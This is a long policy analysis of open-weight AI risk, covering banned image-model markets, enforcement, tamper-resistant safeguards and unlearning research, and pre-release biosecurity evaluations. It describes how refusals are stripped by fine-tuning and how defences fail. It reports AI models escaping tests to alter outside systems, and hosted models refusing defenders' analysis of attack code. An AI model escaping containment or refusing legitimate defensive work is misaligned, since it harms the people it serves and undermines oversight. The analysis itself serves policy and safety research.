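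Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites and counted 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses the major sites prohibit or restrict. They counted versions and copies of a model separately, and the category is broad. Three-quarters of the entries offer sexual or nude images, which are lawful in many countries, and more than a third imitate protected characters. CivArchive, one of the eight sites, indexes models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. It listed 8,318 of the entries, including 997 (12%) that Civitai had already removed but anyone could still get through CivArchive.

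Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, and nearly four-fifths of the entries CivArchive gained that month arrived the next day. Wang and colleagues interpret this as migration, perhaps by developers looking for a more tolerant site. But everything they found on CivArchive had been copied from elsewhere, so a few archivists copying in bulk could explain the jump equally well. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

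The copies are also fairly concentrated. CivArchive keeps many of its backup files on Hugging Face, where the researchers traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts. Wang and colleagues suggest that sites share digital fingerprints of the files they ban, so that when one site removes a file, the others do too. This could work well against exact copies, but altering a file changes its fingerprint, and people often alter image models.

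A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can monitor and refuse requests, much as the provider of a hosted model can, which makes cloud hosts a useful place to intervene. Two such companies offered 3,930 of the models in Wang and colleagues' collection, nearly all of them through Runware. An order to Runware would therefore cut off a large catalogue for everyone who relies on Runware. Stout's case for policing the interfaces of hosted models also applies to cloud hosts.

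Export controls suit physical goods and secrets better than public files. A January 2025 US rule on exporting model weights exempted published weights, and four months later the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the whole rule. Controlling published weights would mean checking the identity of everyone who downloads them, which Just Security warns would destroy open access and still do little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting chips, the obvious chokepoint, can slow the training of future models, but Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that it cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

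Prosecutors can act after a crime, but police must first find the offender, and no provider keeps records when someone runs a model at home. People who sell harmful models are easier to trace because they need customers. Wang and colleagues linked 668 entries, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, to one commission business through two shared documents, one of which advertised 914 completed orders. Sellers also depend on membership and payment services such as Patreon and Ko-fi, which can close their accounts.

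The case for stronger defences applies to software as well as DNA screening. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports of software flaws found with AI and sends them to the organizations that need to fix them. According to Commey, the White House said the clearinghouse had begun to take in and prioritize reports but gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were being fixed. A patch protects only those who install it, and some people have no comparable protection, such as children whose photographs are already online and could be fed to an image model.

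One remedy can also hinder another. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month, the site's response team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial hosted models, but they refused to handle real attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. A ban broad enough to remove such models from clouds and repositories would have taken a tool away from the defenders.

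### MacCarthy's case for enforcement

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks that people give up on enforcement too easily. MacCarthy wants safety reviews to cover both open and closed models, and governments to ban those that fail. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would bind only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people would still have to download the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A US ban can bind all of these companies, and it would push dangerous models onto black markets, like those for stolen credit cards and illicit drugs, which ordinary businesses avoid.

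This argument is persuasive for ordinary users. Most companies won't build a product on a banned model, and a teenager who wants to make a cruel picture of a classmate may not look beyond the first page of search results. It is weaker for the people Amodei worries about, since someone planning a biological attack is already prepared to break more serious laws.

MacCarthy compares the objection to the slogan that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have guns. Guns are a poor comparison because police take a gun out of circulation when they seize it, while a seized file may have a thousand copies. MacCarthy's other examples, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse imagery, are closer comparisons. Laws against both have kept a great deal of material off mainstream services without eliminating it.

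How much a ban after release achieves depends on the harm. If a ban keeps nine out of ten would-be abusers away from a model, it might prevent most of the harassment the model would enable, but the remaining tenth might still be enough to cause a pandemic. A ban after release therefore works best against common, smaller harms and worst against catastrophes, which are the only harms that justify blocking a release under Buytaert's test.

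Timing also matters. MacCarthy describes a cybersecurity test that an outside firm set up wrongly, which let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet and alter another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, 2026, nearly four weeks after it had opened the model to developers. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If a similar problem were discovered four weeks after that release, enforcers would have to track down four weeks of downloads, but if it were discovered the day before, there might be none to track down. MacCarthy's ban would follow a failed assessment, so its success depends heavily on assessing the model before release.

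MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach companies and servers abroad, and proposes cooperation, especially with China, and a rule that any model must pass American safety reviews before its developer can sell in the United States. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions, a harsher measure, "on the table" during the 2026 dispute over Chinese models. The threat of losing market access could influence a company like Moonshot, which has paying customers, but not an anonymous person who shares a model file.

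### How long does expensive hardware help?

Size can protect a model from casual misuse after its release. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page says that Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte per parameter, they take up roughly:

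2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

K3 needs far more memory than a home computer has. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. Commey concludes that for anyone without such equipment, being able to download the model is still far from being able to use it. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore have to rent the equipment, and a cloud company can refuse them, which supports MacCarthy's argument.

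Still, 64 accelerators is a recommendation, and people often run models on less hardware. In late 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 1 trillion parameters, as the leading open-weight model. InfoQ reported that the engineer Awni Hannun ran it on two Apple computers with M3 Ultra chips, without any loss of quality, at about 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

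Whether that is fast enough depends on the task. At 15 tokens a second, Hannun's sample of about 3,500 tokens takes around four minutes, and someone seeking laboratory advice could wait that long. In its hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute lets a model use 100 million tokens in a simulated computer network. Writing that many at Hannun's speed would take 77 days. The real figure would be lower, because much of the total is text the model reads, which is faster than writing. Still, slow hardware is a bigger obstacle to a long automated cyberattack than to a conversation about pathogens.

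Developers also make smaller models on purpose. DeepSeek released R1 with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model runs on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. A smaller derivative usually loses some ability, so someone would have to test it to find out whether a dangerous skill survived.

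Renting has also become cheap. In July 2026, the institute estimated that one of those 100-million-token runs cost about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices exclude labour and everything else an attack requires, and using the same number of tokens does not mean the models performed equally well. But $1.19 would not deter an attacker, so the obstacle is finding one host that will accept them as a customer.

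There is no good estimate of how long the need for expensive hardware keeps most people from using a particular model capability. According to Commey, nobody has measured how long attackers need to get an adequate alternative. The delay is still useful if defenders repair their systems in the meantime. A regulator who counts on it should have some idea of how fast defenders make those repairs, and should expect the protection to shrink even if the developer does nothing more.

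### Harm shown, then remedy: Stable Diffusion

Image models are the best test so far of waiting for harm and then responding. Developers published the weights, researchers documented serious abuse, companies removed a model, and lawmakers passed new criminal laws.

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. It released the weights with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content that anyone could easily switch off. The company had run a trial beforehand, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no report that its testers had tried to produce sexual images of people without their consent. DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image model what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs, came out a month later. The AI company Runway created version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, and Stability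 AI paid for the computing power.

In June 2023, researchers from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety organization Thorn reported that offenders were already using open image models to make child sexual abuse images, sometimes after fine-tuning the models on real abuse images. In October, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users of one dark-web forum had posted in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

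In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) then examined the models' training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the internet. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford observatory, compared the collection with databases of known abuse images and found many hundreds of matches. Outside organizations confirmed more. A model trained on pictures of children and, separately, on adult pornography can combine the two even without abuse images in its training data, so removing the illegal pictures would not have been enough to prevent it from generating such material.

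Thiel called on legitimate sites to stop offering the older Stable Diffusion models, especially those without safeguards. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making one version disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet". Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In August 2024 it was still the most popular image generator there, with more than 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, so the number of users was probably lower, but the figure shows how widely developers relied on the model.

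Runway removed the model at the end of that month, 14 months after the Stanford and Thorn report. Hugging Face and Civitai had by then been asked, for the article, why they hosted it, but Runway told reporters that it was retiring code that nobody maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Hugging Face said that it had not taken the model down itself. Civitai kept its copy and hundreds of derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

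The removal made little visible difference to the supply of derivatives. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues still found 4,812 entries built on Stable Diffusion's 1.x and 2.x versions, more than a fifth of the entries that named a base model. Stability AI says it filtered the training data of its later versions, but two model families descended from SDXL, one of those versions, account for another 12,696 entries. Most of these entries are unrelated to children, but across the whole collection, 1,105 advertised sexual content involving minors.

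Many of the derivatives are small add-ons known as LoRAs, which change a base model's output without replacing the model. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that an offender can make one that reproduces a specific child from 20 to 30 pictures, in as little as 15 minutes, on an ordinary computer. The file is small enough to share privately and works offline, so removing the base model from a mainstream site does not affect it. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models, including some that imitated known abuse victims.

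It is harder to say what happened to the amount of abuse imagery. The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, and its count of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The charity cautions that the totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025. The figures show that the response did not bring the problem under control, but they don't identify the model behind each image, so nobody can tell from them whether removing version 1.5 prevented any abuse imagery.

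The late response still did some good. LAION's operators released a cleaned version of the collection, so developers can train future models without those pictures. Ten companies, including Civitai and Stability AI, promised to follow child-safety principles. Because this kind of abuse recurs daily, a remedy that arrives two years late can protect later victims, but it would not help after a single catastrophic attack.

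Some of the remedies would also have been much easier to apply before release. Tools for matching pictures against lists of known abuse images already existed, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking collections with them. Filtering a collection before training is a large job, but one organization can do it. After release, the same problem required action from several websites, thousands of model makers, police forces and parliaments.

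Remedies may work better for the largest language models than they did for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion runs on consumer hardware, so barring it from clouds would have achieved much less than barring Kimi K3 would. The failure of remedies in its case is better evidence about small models, and about what may happen with large ones once they run on cheap machines.

Criminal law came last, with the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* receiving Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, more than three and a half years after Stable Diffusion's release. A section headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. After the Act passed, the official text still listed the section as "prospective", meaning it had not yet taken effect. The offence covers private copies on laptops,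 which delisting cannot remove, but police have to find them. A general-purpose model like Stable Diffusion 1.5 also probably falls outside the definition until somebody adapts it for that purpose.

Other jurisdictions were further behind when the IWF reviewed them in March 2026. EU institutions were negotiating a similar offence. No US federal law explicitly banned the generators, although prosecutors could charge people for producing the images. One district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material.

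Britain also decided to let designated organizations such as the IWF test whether AI models can produce abuse imagery. The charity wants that testing to begin before models are released.

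## Can safeguards survive in published weights?

Nobody can recall a published model, but that would matter less if its weights could do little harm in anyone's hands. A regulator could then wait for evidence of harm at lower risk. However, a determined person who has the weights of today's open-weight models can defeat their safeguards. Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, though mostly in small models and only for some subjects.

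### Refusing and not knowing

Developers usually protect a model by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. After the model has learned from an enormous amount of text, they train it further on examples of such refusals. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that this changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals.

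People can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on common, harmless data can erode its guardrails, so a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own records may make it less safe without noticing.

Some developers try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but the knowledge tends to come back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile retraining. Harmless retraining can also bring the knowledge back. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. The best unlearning method they tried cut the biology score of Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight model, from 83% to 44%. They then fine-tuned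 the model on ordinary instructions, leaving out life-science material, and the score rose to 78%.

If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes more time, more data and some expertise.

### Training against tampering

One approach keeps the usual order, with the safeguard added after the main training, but tries to make the safeguard hard to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which rehearses attacks during training:

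1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. The developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model to recover the dangerous knowledge.
3. The developer measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that it would work less well.
4. The same adjustment penalizes damage to the model's general ability.

For biology, the researchers repeated this cycle 750 times, each time trying to reduce a total penalty:

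total penalty = 4 × (success of the simulated attacks) + 1 × (damage to general ability)

The first results were encouraging. Without a defence, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and it averaged only 35.2% across 26 different attacks, while models with rival defences rose above 61%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

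TAR did much worse in a later, broader test of whether models keep refusing harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five models with added defences. It tried 40 settings for each attack and scored from 0 to 1 how fully the model helped with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a ruined model is little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

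TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12. Before any attack, the TAR model also scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version, partly because it ignored the required answer format. The researchers then applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Larger models fared no better in a preliminary check. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after one attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

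Developers tend to overestimate how much retraining these defences can withstand. Casper and colleagues, in a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, observed that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a durability claim that only the developer has tested.

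### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed dangerous material, mainly about biology, from the training data before training began. Most of the team came from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The researchers first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the whole training set for those terms. About nine in ten documents contained too few of them to be flagged and were kept. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then identify which flagged documents were harmless. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

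The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that prevents a model from comparing the possible answers, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by retraining them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this, which was more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training can withstand. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge.

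This is the best evidence that protection can last in published weights, but O'Brien and colleagues question whether 10,000 steps is enough. Their attack took about 17 hours on two accelerators, and someone equipped to do a hundred steps can probably do thousands. They expect the training material to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The WMDP questions and data, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce, which would stop most individuals but probably not a government.

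Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies later. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A model connected to a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model in a way that disrupts its processing of harmful text, stopped the filtered models from using the passages, but none of the defences tested held when the researchers both supplied passages and retrained the models.

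O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find a document with a search tool can read it without a model's help. That is fair when the user only wants a fact, but less reassuring when the user is a novice who cannot follow the document, because language models are good at explaining difficult texts.

A developer also has to choose the filter before training. If testers find a dangerous ability in the finished model, removing it by filtering means paying for another training run. Outsiders can't easily check the filtering either. Several large companies have mentioned filtering their data, but as of August 2025 none had explained exactly what it removed or how well the removal worked. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this research but avoid revealing details of their training. A regulator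 who wanted to give credit for filtering would need records from before training.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model that is ignorant for everybody, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to avoid this with a method called GRAM, developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. The developer adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject and then controls which parts learn from which text:

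- When the model reads general text, its general weights learn. A randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on as well, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
- When it reads about virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only some of the time.

Most of the specialized knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the module and publish the rest, while keeping a complete version for laboratories it has vetted.

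The researchers tested GRAM on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering would have. When they hid the labels on half the training text, GRAM did better than filtering, because a filter lets unlabelled virology through as ordinary text. Each model's score was the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model had completed when it predicted the sensitive text equally well. The filtered model scored 0.85 and the GRAM model 0.60, where lower means less knowledge. The researchers think that once a module starts to specialize, it also absorbs similar unlabelled text. This would be an advantage, since no one can label a frontier training set perfectly.

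The evidence on tampering is more limited. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens of material, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that removing a module impaired larger models more, relative to complete models of the same size. But they also note that larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to lack. Public safety depends on absolute ability, so a very large model without its virology module could still be capable enough in virology to be dangerous.

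In the July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei cited this work as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

GRAM has to be part of training from the start. REX, an October 2026 method from Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adapts the idea to existing models. It works on models built from many small sub-networks called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. The developer adds eight new experts to each layer that contains experts, copying the ones the router picks unusually often for hazardous text. Further training on hazardous text changes only the new experts, while training on general text changes only the old ones, whose hazardous knowledge gradually fades. The developer then removes the new experts and uses light unlearning to reduce the hazardous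 knowledge that remains.

After removal, the Qwen3.5 model's biology score dropped from 83% to 32%. Fine-tuning then raised it to only 43%, whereas the same fine-tuning had brought the unlearned version back to 78%. Results varied by model, and Intern-S2 recovered from 30% to 55%. REX also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of academic knowledge by three to four points, while the unlearned version's score hardly changed.

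Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with the removable experts still attached, so those experts absorbed much of the new hazardous learning, and removing them removed that learning too. Someone who downloaded the published version would be retraining it without those experts. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can finish preparing a model without much of the hazardous knowledge returning, but it doesn't show how well the published model would resist an attacker. The Qwen3.5 model is also small by current standards, with 35 billion parameters, an eightieth of Kimi K3's total.

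### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of a model's training documents. It seems to fail for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Much of the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen is specialized in this way. Removing it does some damage to neighbouring subjects. In Jin and colleagues' tests, biology and health made up 15% of the questions on the academic test but more than half of the lost marks.

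Hacking draws much more on ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake and work out its consequences has much of what it needs to attack software, and a filter that removed those abilities would ruin the model for programmers. Software also gives results immediately, while a biology experiment may take days, so a model that controls a computer may rediscover by trial and error what the filter removed.

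The REX results do not refute this, although cybersecurity scores fell close to chance on all three models and rose less after fine-tuning than the biology scores did. The cybersecurity test is multiple-choice, and a model can fail it and still find a flaw in a program. The tests of general ability did not include writing software, so they could not show whether programming had suffered. A better experiment would have the stripped model attack a simulated network, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with complete models, and also give it ordinary programming work.

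Removing an open-weight model's knowledge of attack code would also make it less useful to defenders. A model without that knowledge might have been no use to Hugging Face after the July break-in.

### What removable safeguards still do

A safeguard that an expert can remove still affects people who would never try to remove it. Someone who asks for help with a cruel or dangerous idea on impulse may give up when the model refuses. Because the largest models are expensive to alter, most people will use the versions supplied by developers or cloud hosts.

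Some experimental evidence supports this. When Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack and tuned one of the defences against it, the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence helped much less on a Llama model, where the score fell only to 0.41, and it failed against the full-strength attack on both models. None of these experiments measured how many real users a refusal deters.

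Safeguards deter misuse less once somebody shares a copy with them removed, because the next user only has to find it. Delisting such copies can prolong the deterrent effect, but like a ban after release, it helps more against harassment than against a catastrophe. The developer of a model that could help cause a pandemic should judge it as though its refusals were already gone. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did much the same when it tested a worst case for gpt-oss.

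## What evidence of danger can be had before release?

Tests before release can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that a model would not help an attacker. The fullest evidence concerns biology, where researchers have run controlled trials with people as well as tests of models alone.

### From exam questions to controlled trials

The cheapest test is a set of exam questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, writes several such tests. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider potential weapons. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. SecureBio reports that expert biologists had a median score below 31% on questions matched to their fields.

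For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI gave the test to 13 open-weight models, including Beam, which it was about to publish. Beam scored highest, at 61%, and the weakest model scored 48%. A rule against publishing any model that beats the experts would therefore have blocked all 13. The test was useful as a warning when few models could pass it, but it no longer distinguishes one new model from another.

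Other tests give the model software tools and a task, such as designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), the best models already match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In a physical check, a laboratory robot successfully assembled the DNA using instructions written by one of OpenAI's models. This is one step of many, but it shows that a model's instructions can work in a real laboratory.

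These tests usually examine the model as its developer built it. An attacker with the weights can modify the model, so a developer can train a copy for misuse and test that. Comparing the copy with models and tools that people already have gives an estimate of marginal risk. But a beginner may not be able to use the information a model can provide. To find out whether beginners can use it, researchers need a controlled trial in which some people work with the model and others with only the internet.

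### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, and published it in August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers played the attacker. They imagined a team that was skilled at training AI and could spend more than $1 million on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They worked on the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers:

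1. To remove the refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its general ability survived.
2. To raise its skill in biology, they trained it to work with a web browser on public and private biology datasets. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
3. To raise its skill in hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

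They then ran eight biology tests, four of their own and four from SecureBio, to compare the misuse-trained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

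The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four tests and lost on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though its lead was clear only in troubleshooting experiments. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late to be included in SecureBio's tests. The hacking copy hardly improved. It scored below o3, and neither model could break through any of five simulated networks without hints.

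OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. It decided to publish partly for that reason.

The study is a good model for other developers because it tested what an attacker could make gpt-oss do. Its main weakness is that it compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that had no misuse training. OpenAI points out that this understates what the rivals could do, so the true gap was probably smaller than the measured one. The study also understates how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also acknowledged that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release was a large step.

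Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured against a standard that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. SecureBio, an outside group, did help test gpt-oss, which partly answers the objection, but no outsider had a say in whether the results were good enough.

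The hacking result also went out of date quickly. Less than a year later, newer OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A reassuring result for one model is therefore very weak evidence that its successors are safe.

### Do people do better with a model?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

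Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The detailed results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models did worst at choosing DNA sequences and reagents, where they were often wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more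 helpful than any single model.

This null result does rule out mid-2025 models turning most beginners into virus makers within eight weeks. Only 4 of 77 finished, and a standard calculation from those numbers puts the true completion rate below about 13%.

The trial does not rule out that AI doubles a beginner's chances of finishing. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

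The result also does not cover other users or later models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended, when newer models were already in use. Few developers will delay a release that long for a trial of the finished model, so regulators will often have to rely on trials of earlier models.

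AI clearly helps novices with computer-based biology work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, which made the design weaker than a full randomized trial, but chance is unlikely to explain an interval so far above 1. Novices with AI also outperformed human experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices could have got more out of them.

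The two trials are compatible, because a model can answer hard virology questions and still be of limited use to someone who cannot tell that the cells they are culturing are dying.

In a third study, a developer found a danger before it had hurt anyone and reduced it before wide deployment, as supporters of early evidence hope will happen. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an Amazon model before its release. They had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with its help. They found no material benefit among the 139 people assigned to biology, but they did find one for radiological weapons. Amazon then gave the model further training and updated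 its content filter, and when the tests were repeated, the model was below the thresholds.

### "Shown" and "not ruled out"

The same test results can support opposite decisions, depending on what a developer or regulator has to prove. The safety report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 distinguishes "rule-in" tests, which can establish that a model has crossed a danger threshold, from "rule-out" tests, which can establish that it has not. A model's results may not be enough to establish either.

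In a small trial of Anthropic's Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. Anthropic calculated this as a 2.53-fold improvement. It had decided that a factor of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable.

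Opus 4 easily passes a standard that requires danger to be shown. Its factor was about half of what Anthropic considered alarming and was below the acceptable limit, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. Yet Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule the danger out. This was reasonable with such small groups, since the factor would have been above 3 if the internet group had averaged 20% instead of 25%. Outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model had also found substantially more risk in some parts of the process.

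Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the decision "a precautionary measure" and says the company had not determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the weights and classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic said it might return to the weaker standard if further evaluation showed that standard was enough.

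The precaution caused fairly little disruption, because Opus 4 is a hosted model and customers could still use it. A developer of open weights with the same ambiguous result has to choose whether to publish the weights at all.

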